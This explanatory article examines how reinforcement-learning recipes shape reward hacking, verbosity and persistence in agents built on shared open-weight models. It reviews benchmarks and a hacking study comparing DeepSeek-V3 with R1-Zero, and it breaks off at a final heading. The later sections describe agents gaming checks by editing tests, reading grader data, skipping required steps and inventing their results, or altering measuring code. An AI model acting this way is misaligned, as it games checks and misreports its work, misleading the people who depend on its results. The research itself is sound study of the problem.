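# How reinforcement-learning recipes change the behaviour of agents built on the same open-weight model

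## Base models, training recipes and the three behaviours

An open-weight language model is one whose weights, the billions of numbers set by training, anyone can download. Many companies and research groups take the same open-weight model and train it further with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and has its weights adjusted to favour whatever scored well. The results are often agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line or a search engine. Two agents built on the same model share most of their training, so a difference in their behaviour is a clue to what the later training did. The three behaviours considered here are reward hacking, which is scoring well through a flaw in the test instead of doing the task; verbosity, which is how much text the model produces; and persistence,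 which is how long it keeps working before it stops.

### From text predictor to agent

Training begins with pretraining, which produces the base model. A network starts with random weights and adjusts them to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that this objective treats every token as equally important, whatever its quality, and that the resulting model continues documents but does not reliably answer requests.

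Developers now usually follow pretraining with a shorter stage of mid-training on selected data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models. They were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then mid-trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then trained on 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of input they can handle. The mid-training data deliberately include instructions and written-out reasoning, so some behaviour that appears to come from later training may already be present in the base model.

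Everything after this is post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers or transcripts of agents at work. Some developers, including the Olmo team, follow it with preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers. RL usually comes last. In RL, the model generates its own attempts instead of imitating examples, and a score determines which attempts become more probable. In RL from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result directly. JetBrains used such checks for its Mellum 2 models. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every training prompt allowed an unambiguous check, so a learned reward model was unnecessary and would have added noise.

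*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formally describes how RL on an agent differs from RL on a chatbot. The chatbot's decision problem has one step, in which it writes a single reply and is scored on it. The agent sees only part of the state of its surroundings and chooses either text or a tool action. The action may change those surroundings, and the agent then chooses again. Reward can arrive at the end, for completing the task, or along the way, for instance when a unit test passes. Persistence, in the sense of further turns and tool calls, is possible only for the agent, because a chatbot can write a longer reply but has no next turn.

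### Why so many groups start from the same few models

Developers build on existing open-weight models largely because training a model from scratch is expensive. Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Pretraining, mid-training and the long-input stage took roughly 47 of those days, and post-training took only nine. A group that downloads finished weights skips the 47 days. It can also fine-tune the model on its own data and run the result on its own hardware, which Hugging Face (2026), the company behind the main hosting site for open models, singles out as attractions for governments.

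*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts a model as open-weight if its weights are available for download, whatever the licence and however little the developer reveals about it. Ettinger and colleagues contrast open-weight models with fully open releases such as Olmo, which also include the training data and intermediate checkpoints. Most groups that retrain another developer's model therefore cannot inspect how it was originally trained.

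The choice of model has narrowed. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 1% of new fine-tunes and adaptations on Hugging Face in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Qwen also made up about half of the open-weight choices in 2026 papers that used a single model family, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The total number of Qwen derivatives is less certain. Hugging Face counted 151,448 in a report that Constellation Research quotes, while Alibaba's own figure, in Fortune (2026), is over 300,000. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts any model made by training, merging or merely compressing another model's weights as a derivative, so these totals don't show how many groups ran RL.

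Size and licence help explain the concentration. Lambert and Brand credit the earlier popularity of Meta's Llama 3 to a permissive licence and a range of sizes, and the Qwen3 series alone has 66 models, some small enough for a laboratory with few GPUs. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) observes that RL has nothing to reinforce if a model never produces a correct answer. It suggests that Qwen2.5 is popular as a starting point partly because it often produces a correct answer within eight tries. A company may choose its base model more deliberately. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, chose and then trained Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor compared candidates on coding knowledge, state tracking and how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and also considered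 the speed and cost of serving them.

### The parts of an RL recipe

The weights from which a run begins are its starting checkpoint. The recipe is everything else that the group decides.

A training recipe includes the environment, which is the set of tasks, tools, files and limits within which the model acts. Cursor's environments imitate sessions in its product, where the agent can read and edit files, run shell commands, and search the code or the web. The mixture of tasks can change during a run. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models in the open, sorts tasks into easy, normal and hard pools by how often the model currently solves them, and discards those the model always solves or always fails (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*).

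A grader gives the finished attempt a numerical reward. The grader may be an answer checker, a test suite or another model acting as judge, and the reward is often a sum of several terms. Cursor, for example, rewards correct code, adds terms for coding style and communication, and subtracts points for lapses such as writing a to-do list and not finishing it. The loss function then converts rewards into changes to the weights.

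Prompts are part of the recipe too. Liu and colleagues gave models the same mathematics questions in three forms: with a template containing instructions to reason between marked tags, with one containing instructions to work step by step and give the final answer in a set format, and with no template. An agent's prompt also includes the system message and the required format for tool calls. The harness is the software that supplies the prompt and reads the model's output. Cursor uses the same harness in training and in its product.

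An attempt must end when it reaches its limit on tokens or turns. Prime Intellect's set-up first allowed 48,000 tokens, but the company found that some of its harder environments needed at least 64,000 and had to rearrange memory to reach 72,000. When an attempt overruns, some groups leave it out of the update, while Cursor keeps it in. Groups must also choose how long to train, including how many updates to make and whether to repeat tasks. Cursor never trains twice on the same prompt.

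### One coding task in one training step

Suppose the task is to repair a function that mishandles 29 February. The environment is a container, an isolated copy of a machine, that holds the code. The harness gives the model a prompt with the bug report and a list of tools. The model might first open a file, and the tool returns its contents. The model continues, with each action depending on the prompt and everything that has happened since, until it signals that it is finished or reaches a limit. The whole sequence is one rollout. The grader then runs a test suite on the final code and gives a score of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

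One rollout is not enough for the most common loss function, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. Say the group has four. Because the model samples its tokens at random, they diverge: one fixes the function, one edits the wrong file, one stops too soon, and one runs out of turns. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. GRPO gives each attempt an advantage:

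A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √0.1875, or about 0.433. The successful attempt receives 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure receives −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the first attempt more probable and those of the other three less probable, with a cap on how much one update can change these probabilities.

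Prime Intellect's system divides this work among three programs. An inference service generates the rollouts, an orchestrator gathers them with their scores, and a trainer computes the new weights, which the orchestrator passes back to the inference service. The programs run at the same time, so a long rollout may start under one version of the weights and finish under a later one.

Several features of the formula are relevant to the three behaviours. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, as Wang and colleagues stress, so training reinforces a pointless tool call in the successful attempt along with the repair. The advantage also depends only on the rewards, so if the first attempt had passed by overwriting the tests, its advantage would still be +1.73. If all four attempts had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task.

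Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in reward. If all four attempts succeed but the grader deducts 0.01 from one of them for wordiness, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.99, and the advantages are about +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. The 0.01 deduction now has as large an effect on the advantages as the difference between success and failure did before. Cursor drops this division for that reason. It also drops GRPO's division by the length of the attempt, a term that directly affects verbosity.

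### Measuring the three behaviours

Reward hacking means earning reward or a passing score through a flaw in the grader or environment instead of doing the intended task. In the example above, an agent might rewrite the failing test, or add a line that returns the expected answer only for the date in the test. The usual measure is the hack rate, the share of attempts in which a detector finds hacking. The detector can be a rule that flags any change to test files, a second set of tests that the agent can't access, or a person or model reading the transcript. These methods will give different results. The rule misses the line written for the test date, and may flag legitimate work on a task that required new tests. A second set of tests can't by itself distinguish a hack from an ordinary mistake. The hack rate also depends on the tasks and environment. It is zero for every model if the environment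 has no flaws, and a stronger model may hack less simply because it can solve more of the tasks properly. A hack rate therefore means very little unless it is reported with its definition, detector and tasks.

Verbosity is the number of tokens a model produces for a task, in its reasoning and in its answer. Persistence is how long an agent keeps acting before it answers, stops or gives up, counted in turns, in tool calls or as a share of the budget used. Developers do not always keep the two apart. Cursor's graders subtract a penalty for effort,

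C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where k and q set the shape of the curve and x is a weighted sum of thinking tokens, tool-calling tokens, tool-output tokens, final-message tokens, tool calls and turns. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, so extra effort costs more on a quick job than on a long one. As a training signal this makes sense. As a measurement, x would blur a talkative agent with a dogged one, and it includes text that the model did not write: a single command that prints a long log adds thousands of tool-output tokens.

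Token counts are informative only when compared on the same tasks and alongside accuracy. A hard proof takes more tokens than a sum, and a long answer may be worth its length if it is right and a shorter one is wrong. A token limit can also distort the counts, because an attempt that the harness cuts off at 32,000 tokens counts as 32,000 however long it would have run.

Turn and call counts are, if anything, harder to interpret. An agent that stops after five turns may have finished or given up, and one that sends several tool calls in a single turn can have a low turn count but a high call count. Many of the calls may also be wasted. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which follows one agent through its training stages, describes an early checkpoint that often repeated the same batch of commands turn after turn. Repetition is not always a fault, though, since nearly all repeated commands in the released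 version of that agent were waits for a stalled terminal. Whether persistence is useful depends on what the extra turns accomplished, which these counts don't measure.

### A short family tree

Sibling models are models trained differently from the same base model. The table lists some with documented lineages. These include reasoning models that *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) catalogues by base and method, a pair from the lineage tables of *Witness Overlap* (2026), and a second coding agent that Cursor built on Kimi K2.5.

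| Shared model | Descendant | Training after the shared model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL only | Wang and colleagues |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, RL, SFT, RL | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Oat-Zero-1.5B | RL only | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | SFT | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | RL on top of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
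| Qwen3-8B | OpenThinker-Agent-v1-SFT | SFT | *Witness Overlap* |
| | OpenThinker-Agent-v1 | RL | *Witness Overlap* |
| GLM-4.5-Air-Base | INTELLECT-3 | SFT, then RL, by Prime Intellect | Senghaas and colleagues |
| | GLM-4.5-Air | post-training by Z.ai, the base's developer | Senghaas and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | more pretraining, brief SFT, then RL | *Composer 2 Technical Report* |
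| | Composer 2.5 | further training by Cursor, including RL | Cursor |
| Olmo 3 Base | Olmo 3 Think | SFT, preference tuning, RL | Ettinger and colleagues |
| | Olmo 3 Instruct | the same stages, with data that favour short answers | Ettinger and colleagues |
| | Olmo 3 RL-Zero (7B) | RL only | Ettinger and colleagues |

Not every model in the left-hand column is strictly a base model. Cursor calls Kimi K2.5 its base, but the Kimi Team (2026) states in *Kimi K2.5* that the released checkpoint is already post-trained, and DeepLearning.AI's article *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce* traces it back to an earlier model, Kimi K2-Base. Cursor therefore started from weights that Moonshot had already trained with RL. Qwen3-8B is also a post-trained release. Oat-Zero-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview share a base model but started RL from different checkpoints, one of which had already been through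 a round of imitation training. The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models come closest to differing only in recipe, because the Olmo team ran RL on the same 7B base separately for mathematics, code, instruction following and a general mix.

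## What a comparison of released models can show

Sibling models share their pretraining, so pretraining cannot explain why one hacks its tests and the other doesn't. The difference must come from what developers did to the shared model, from how the two models were tested, or from chance. The comparison doesn't show that RL caused the difference, because in this natural experiment nobody assigned the recipes at random, and developers who change the RL usually change other things as well.

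### What else differs between siblings

The starting checkpoint can matter more than the RL. Oat-Zero-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview both descend from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and both were trained with RL on mathematics. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the length of their responses on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The median was 1,166 tokens for Oat-Zero and 9,780 for DeepScaleR. The gap between their starting checkpoints was even larger. Oat-Zero's RL began from the base model, with a median of 1,114 tokens, while DeepScaleR's began from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, with a median of 16,363. RL barely changed Oat-Zero's response length and cut DeepScaleR's by 40%, so someone who compared only the finished models could wrongly conclude that DeepScaleR's recipe makes responses longer.

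Most of that length came from SFT. DeepSeek trained the distilled model to imitate transcripts from R1, its stronger and much larger model, and the median length rose about fifteenfold. Imitation may also change how readily a model gives up. Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave no usable answer to 1,136 questions in a factual set, compared with 102 for a sibling trained on R1's transcripts. R1 had been through RL, so some of these habits may come from R1's RL.

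Continued pretraining, as in Cursor's Composer 2, weakens the comparison at its root, because the siblings then no longer share all their pretraining.

Even models trained from the same starting checkpoint often differ in several parts of the recipe at once. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B started from the same distilled model as DeepScaleR and scored 7 points higher on AIME 2024 in Tu and colleagues' tests. Its recipe, ProRL, combines unusually long training, a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, and periodic resets. Comparing the two released models can't show how much each part of the recipe contributed to the 7-point difference.

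Groups also choose a base model because it suits their method, which can make the method look better than it would on another model. Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of each problem in MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems, and asked them to complete the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the correct answer on 58% of the problems, compared with 2.8% for a small Llama 3 model. On AIME 2025, a newer set, Qwen scored zero. Its pretraining data probably included many of the older problems, so RL could raise its score on them partly by drawing out memorised answers. *Mirage or Method?* links several surprising RL claims, such as that one training example can work as well as a whole dataset, to how well the model already suited the task.

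The harness and the sampling temperature can both change the measured gap between siblings. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-Preview, a coding agent trained from it with RL, on the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified. They used two harnesses, their own minimal nano-agent and R2E-Gym, in which DeepSWE had trained. They also varied the temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its tokens. At the temperatures recommended by each model's developers, DeepSWE's solve rate was 15.0 percentage points higher than Qwen's in nano-agent and 10.5 points higher in R2E-Gym. At temperature 0, it was 4.0 points higher in nano-agent and 3.1 points lower in R2E-Gym. Depending on the harness and temperature, a tester could therefore conclude that DeepSWE's training helped a great deal or did slight harm. A third model, Mistral's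 Devstral-2, solved 63.5% of the tasks in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a larger difference than any between the siblings.

The computing resources available to an agent also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that one Claude model's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose by 6 points when Anthropic removed strict resource limits and kept the same harness. On one task, some models begin by installing a large collection of Python libraries, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Models that work out the mathematics with the standard library avoid the problem. Two models trained from the same base that differed only in this habit could therefore swap ranks when the memory limit changed. The crash would also cut the run short, so anyone measuring persistence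 by simply counting turns would score the model low.

### Two bases and two recipes

A better design applies each of two recipes to each of two base models. Suppose recipe 1 grades with hidden tests and recipe 2 grades with tests the agent can edit. The hack rates below are invented.

| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Effect of recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 10% | 14% | +4 points |
| Base B | 16% | 50% | +34 points |
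| Effect of base B | +6 points | +36 points | |

The main effect of the recipe is its average effect across the bases, (4 + 34) / 2 = 19 points. The main effect of the base is its average effect across the recipes, (6 + 36) / 2 = 21 points. The interaction is the difference between the recipe's effects on the two bases, 34 − 4 = 30 points. Subtracting along the bottom row also gives 36 − 6 = 30. With an interaction this large, the 19-point average poorly describes the recipe's effect on either base.

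A group that works only with base A sees only the top row. It would correctly report that recipe 2 adds 4 points, but it could not infer the 34 from its data. More attempts would only make its estimate of the 4 more precise. The group can't calculate the interaction, which is the difference between the 4 and a number it has never measured. Most of the RL recipes that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested appear on only one base, so comparisons among those models usually have this gap.

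Interactions are also harder to measure than main effects. If each of the four hack rates has an independent standard error of s, each main effect has a standard error of s and the interaction has one of 2s, so measuring the interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many runs. The size of the interaction also depends on whether effects are measured in percentage points or as ratios. If base B's rates had been 20% and 28%, recipe 2 would have added twice as many points on base B as on base A, but it would have multiplied the hack rate by 1.4 on both.

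### What was left of the reported gains

In 2025 Hochlehnert and colleagues tested how much chance and test settings could explain the published differences between reasoning models. They ran nine models, six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion, on three sets of mathematics problems, using 20 random seeds for each model. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds. The variation was largest on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have only 30 and 40 problems, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points.

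The upper end of that range looks more like the gap between the best and worst seeds than a standard deviation. A score based on 30 independent answers cannot have a true standard deviation above about 9 points, and the group's later results, over ten seeds, show standard deviations of 3 to 8 points for the related 1.5B models on AIME 2024. That variation is still too large for one run on 30 problems to separate two models that are 5 points apart.

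Test settings had effects of a similar size. Changing the temperature moved some scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on five computing clusters moved its AIME score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds. Changing the testing software left DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B at 26.6% but lowered s1.1-7B from 22.2% to 17.7%. A change in the test can therefore affect models unequally and create a gap between two that had scored the same.

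The group then re-tested RL descendants of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B on six benchmarks, using the same software and hardware throughout and tuning the settings for each model. The developers of the three Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but the group found no significant improvement. Another descendant, FastCuRL, gained nearly 8 points on AIME 2024 but under 5 on AIME 2025, and the group suspected overfitting to the older benchmarks. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly. RL worked better when it started from Qwen2.5 base models. For example, Oat-Zero-1.5B scored 73.5% on MATH-500, compared with 51.7% for its base model, although Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 74.7%.

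That was the position in 2025. Tu and colleagues later tested many of the same siblings, averaging 32 answers per problem, and included the newer Nemotron models:

| Model | AIME 2024 score (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | AIME 2024 score (Tu and colleagues) | Median tokens (Tu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (start) | 28.7% | 31.2% | 16,363 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 30.9% | 13,578 |
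| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 29.0% | 14,215 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 30.9% | 14,394 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 31.5% | 13,350 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 38.5% | 9,780 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning | not tested | 45.6% (v1), 51.8% (v2) | 7,786 |

DeepScaleR's gain held up, and the Open-RS models stayed level with their starting point. STILL-3's apparent 6-point lead almost vanished. DeepScaleR is no longer the only clear success, because both Nemotron versions scored well above it. The original finding was about the recipes of early 2025 and does not establish a limit on what RL can do from this checkpoint.

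The last column is more relevant to verbosity. The Open-RS models and STILL-3 are about as accurate as the model they started from, but their median answers are 12 to 18% shorter on AIME 2024 and 21 to 25% shorter on AMC 2023, a change that a comparison of accuracy alone would miss. Tu and colleagues don't report how much length varies between seeds, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the median answer was shorter for all four models on both sets.

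Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer answers were more likely to be wrong, in models trained with either RL or SFT. A sibling that gets more problems right may therefore have a lower median length simply because it produces fewer long wrong answers. Comparing lengths on problems that both models solve would reduce this confound.

A reported gain can also be too large because the starting model's score was underestimated. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven widely shared RL papers, including one that reported gains from random rewards. In most of them, the reported score before RL was well below the one in Qwen's official releases or in standardised tests. In quite a few cases, the model scored lower after RL than the properly measured starting point.

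If a model solves 60 out of 100 problems but writes 15 of those solutions in a format the checker can't read, it scores 45. RL that teaches only the expected format would raise the score to 60, and so would a better prompt or a better checker. Tool calls can cause the same problem. If the harness rejects an agent's first few calls for bad formatting and the run ends, the agent will seem to have given up, and training that fixes the format will seem to have made it more persistent.

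Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not re-run the trained models. Their comparison is strong evidence that the reported gains were overstated, but weaker evidence of how large the true gains were. A better test might have raised the trained model's score as well, and some of the improvement would then remain.

### Repeating the test and repeating the training

Repeating a test on the same weights measures the noise in the test. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each combination of model, harness and temperature ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviations were 0.7 to 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation, because small numerical differences in the software that runs the model can still change which token the model picks.

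A single different token can change whether an agent succeeds. Two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same repair, at temperature 0, began with the same 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole directory and succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median level of run-to-run noise, detecting a 2-point difference between agents takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

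Repeating the test doesn't show how much of the result is due to chance in training. If the developer had trained the model again with another seed, which changes things like the order of the data, the model would have had different weights and might have behaved differently. A released checkpoint comes from one training run, which outsiders usually can't repeat.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) compared many SFT recipes for teaching models to reason in Greek. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than every difference between recipes that they had been trying to explain.

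RL results can vary much less than that. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports three RL runs of a 35-billion-parameter agent for machine-learning tasks, all starting from the same SFT checkpoint. With an outcome-only reward, the runs succeeded on 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% of tasks like those in training, a standard deviation of 1.0 point. This spread doesn't include any random variation from the SFT stage.

These two levels of noise imply very different budgets. With σ as the standard deviation between training runs and Δ as the difference to detect, the usual formula for the number of runs per recipe is

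n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from RL post-training, puts the requirement at 16 seeds for a 5-point gain and about 99 for a 2-point gain, which corresponds to a σ of about 5. If σ is 1, as in *MLToolBench*, four seeds are enough for 2 points. But three runs are a poor basis for estimating σ. Under the usual assumption of a normal distribution, a measured value of 1.0 from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 6.3.

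### Behavioural tests are often smaller still

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak up or stay silent in a group conversation. One RL recipe rewarded correct decisions, and another added a bonus when the decision depended on the model's written reasoning. On a combined measure of accuracy, the starting model scored 0.536 and the two trained versions scored 0.520 and 0.549. These differences were within the variation between runs of one recipe with several seeds, so Mendi and Bent declined to rank the three models.

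The differences in behaviour look larger. The starting model missed 58% of the moments when it should have spoken, while the two trained versions missed 39% and 47%. The test had 400 moments, but the published percentages are consistent with only 38 at which the model should have spoken. If so, the trained versions missed 15 and 18 of them.

Hack rates have the same problem, because hacks are often rare. Suppose one sibling hacks in 5 of 50 attempts and the other in none. If both had the same true rate, all five hacks would come from one model about 6% of the time. That figure is too low if the 50 attempts are ten tries at each of five tasks. One task with an easily edited test file could supply all five hacks, and the comparison would then reveal little about how the two models behave on other tasks.

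Large differences are easier to separate from noise in the test. When one model hacks in 25 of 50 attempts and another in none, and the hacks are spread over many tasks, test noise is no longer a serious explanation, but luck in training still might be. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three SFT runs, 10%, 41% and 3% of answers omitted the requested final line, so changing only the seed moved this behaviour by up to 38 points. The reasoning, however, was in Greek in all three runs. Some habits are evidently much more stable across training runs than others, and a developer's accuracy figures will not show which ones.

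## Independent tests of released models that share a base

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero are both built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, but Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, recorded hacking in 0.6% of V3's attempts and 13.9% of R1-Zero's, a gap far larger than test noise could explain. Thaman, an independent researcher, gave both models the same tasks, prompt and tools, so differences in test settings are unlikely to explain it either. Thaman could not control how the models were trained, because an outside tester has to take released models as they are. The independent evidence on persistence is weaker and comes from two tests of search agents.

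### How the benchmark detects hacking

In Thaman's benchmark, an agent has 15 minutes per task in an isolated environment with a command line, a Python interpreter and no network access. The prompt gives the locations of the task and the output folder, and does not mention monitoring. Every task can be solved honestly, but Thaman also left in shortcuts that are common in public benchmarks, such as grading scripts and leftover data in folders the agent can read.

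The tasks fall into four families of six steps each. The agent can check its own work in the first four steps, while the last two depend on hidden data or on measurements that only the grader makes. Thaman tested the steps both separately and in chains, where each step needs the results of the one before.

| Task family | What the agent does | Hack rate, V3 | Hack rate, R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
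| Data pipeline | cleans event logs, then trains and evaluates a small model on them | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| Log forensics | traces a fault through service logs and writes a script to correct it | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| Performance optimisation | speeds up a program without changing its results | 0.7% | 15.8% |
| Multi-file reconstruction | rebuilds a damaged dataset from fragments | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| Overall | | 0.6% | 13.9% |

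The benchmark logs every command the agent runs and every file it reads or writes. Fixed rules then flag an attempt as a hack if, for example, the agent read data meant for the grader, changed protected files, or submitted results without doing the work needed to produce them. A separate check decides whether the result is correct, so a correct attempt can still be flagged as a hack.

Thaman reviewed 50 flagged attempts by hand and agreed with 47 of the flags. All three false alarms involved agents that listed a folder's contents without using the grader's data in it. A review of 50 unflagged attempts found no missed hacks, but a sample that small can't rule out hacks in as many as 6% of unflagged attempts, ten times V3's reported rate of 0.6%. V3's few flagged hacks were mainly of the same general type as the false alarms, so its true rate could be lower than reported, or higher if some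 hacks went unflagged.

### The rates and the sample sizes

Thaman gives 95% confidence intervals of 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero. The interval for the difference is 8.9 to 17.4 percentage points. R1-Zero's hacks also differed in kind. It mostly skipped required steps and made up their results, or altered the code that measured the outcome. R1-Zero completed 81.2% of the tasks correctly and V3 77.8%, so a lack of ability does not explain R1-Zero's hacking.

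Some of these rates do not fit the stated sample sizes. Each model attempted ten versions of each of the 24 steps, for 240 attempts, or 60 per family. It also attempted 35 chains, for a total of 275. The confidence intervals match 2 hacks in 275 attempts for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero. But those counts give rates of 0.7% and 13.8%, and no whole number of hacks in 275 attempts gives the reported 0.6% or 13.9%.

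The rates for the separate families are a bigger problem. One hack in 60 attempts is 1.7%, so V3 could not have scored 0.4% in the data pipeline family. A non-zero rate that rounds to 0.4% requires at least 223 attempts, and this family would have had only 95 even if all 35 chains had belonged to it. V3's four non-zero rates also require at least four hacks, but its overall interval implies two. R1-Zero's rates have the same problem, because 12.1% of 60 attempts is 7.3 attempts, which is not a whole number.

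Thaman may have weighted the attempts or included further runs. Thaman has promised to release the logs and analysis scripts, which should show whether this is the explanation. The overall gap would remain after any modest correction. If V3 had hacked four times, once in each family, the rates would be 1.5% and 13.8%. The claim that the gap is about equally large in all four families is much less certain, because it depends on the rates that are impossible with these sample sizes.

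The intervals are probably also too narrow, because they treat all 275 attempts as independent even though ten versions of one step have much in common.

### Both siblings had RL

Thaman presents the comparison as one between a model trained mainly with SFT and one trained with RL from the base, but DeepSeek also trained V3 with RL. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes fine-tuning V3-Base on 1.5 million examples and then running RL with GRPO, the algorithm also used for R1-Zero. The prompts covered coding, mathematics, writing, role-play and question answering. Fixed rules graded the answers that a program could check, and a reward model graded the others.

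V3 also learned indirectly from a model trained with RL. DeepSeek used an internal version of R1 to generate reasoning examples, trained specialist models on them with SFT and RL, and selected the specialists' best answers for V3's SFT data.

R1-Zero had a narrower recipe and was trained with RL only. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 10,400 training steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts, all on mathematics, coding and logic. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the required format. Both models were trained with RL, so the benchmark compares a long run of RL on checkable problems with a mixture of SFT and broader RL.

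Comparing R1-Zero with V3 also does not show which of the two recipes changed the hack rate. R1-Zero's RL may have raised it, or V3's post-training may have lowered it from a high starting level. Thaman did not test V3-Base, and a base model is hard to test as an agent. DeepSeek-R1, which had both SFT and long reasoning RL, would have been a useful third model, but it is not among the 13 models in the benchmark. If R1 hacked about as often as V3, that would suggest that SFT on instructions and examples suppresses hacking. If it hacked about as often as R1-Zero, the reasoning RL would be the more likely cause.

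R1-Zero's flagged attempts may also have different causes. Its main type of hack was skipping a required step, which a model never trained to follow instructions might do simply because it follows them poorly. The rules can't distinguish this from deliberate hacking using a log of commands. Poor instruction-following is a less likely explanation for altering the measuring code. Thaman also found an explicit justification in the written reasoning of 72% of hacks, typically that the shortcut was more efficient. However, that figure pools all the models with visible reasoning, and the longer excerpts Thaman prints are reconstructions of recurring patterns.

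Verbosity may also contribute to the gap. R1-Zero's responses grew longer throughout its RL, while DeepSeek limited the length of V3's. When DeepSeek trained an earlier model, V2.5, on reasoning data derived from R1, the average answer on MATH-500 grew from 769 tokens to 1,510. DeepSeek then chose V3's settings to balance accuracy against length. With 15 minutes per task, a model that writes more has less time left for the honest solution, and R1-Zero's written reasoning in one of its hacks cited a lack of time. Thaman does not report token counts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

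DeepSeek avoided learned reward models when training R1-Zero because they are open to hacking, and the training problems called for a single written response, with no files to tamper with. It would therefore also be a mistake to conclude that R1-Zero learned to hack from a weak grader. If RL did cause the hacking, the behaviour must have carried over from quite different tasks.

Thaman acknowledges that the two models differ in their whole post-training but still calls the result strong evidence that RL-dominated training is associated with hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, calls it only "suggestive evidence". The weaker description is better because the test compared a single pair of models whose recipes differ in several ways. Thaman also does not state which release of V3 the test used, and DeepSeek's 2024 report describes only the first release.

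Thaman adds that models from other companies follow the same pattern. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-4o hacked in 0.9% of attempts and its reasoning model o3 in 11.8%. These two models are not known to share a base, so pretraining could explain part of the difference. RL evidently does not always lead to a high hack rate, since Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no recorded hacks, and Thaman describes RL as one component of their training.

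### Harder tasks and better-protected tests

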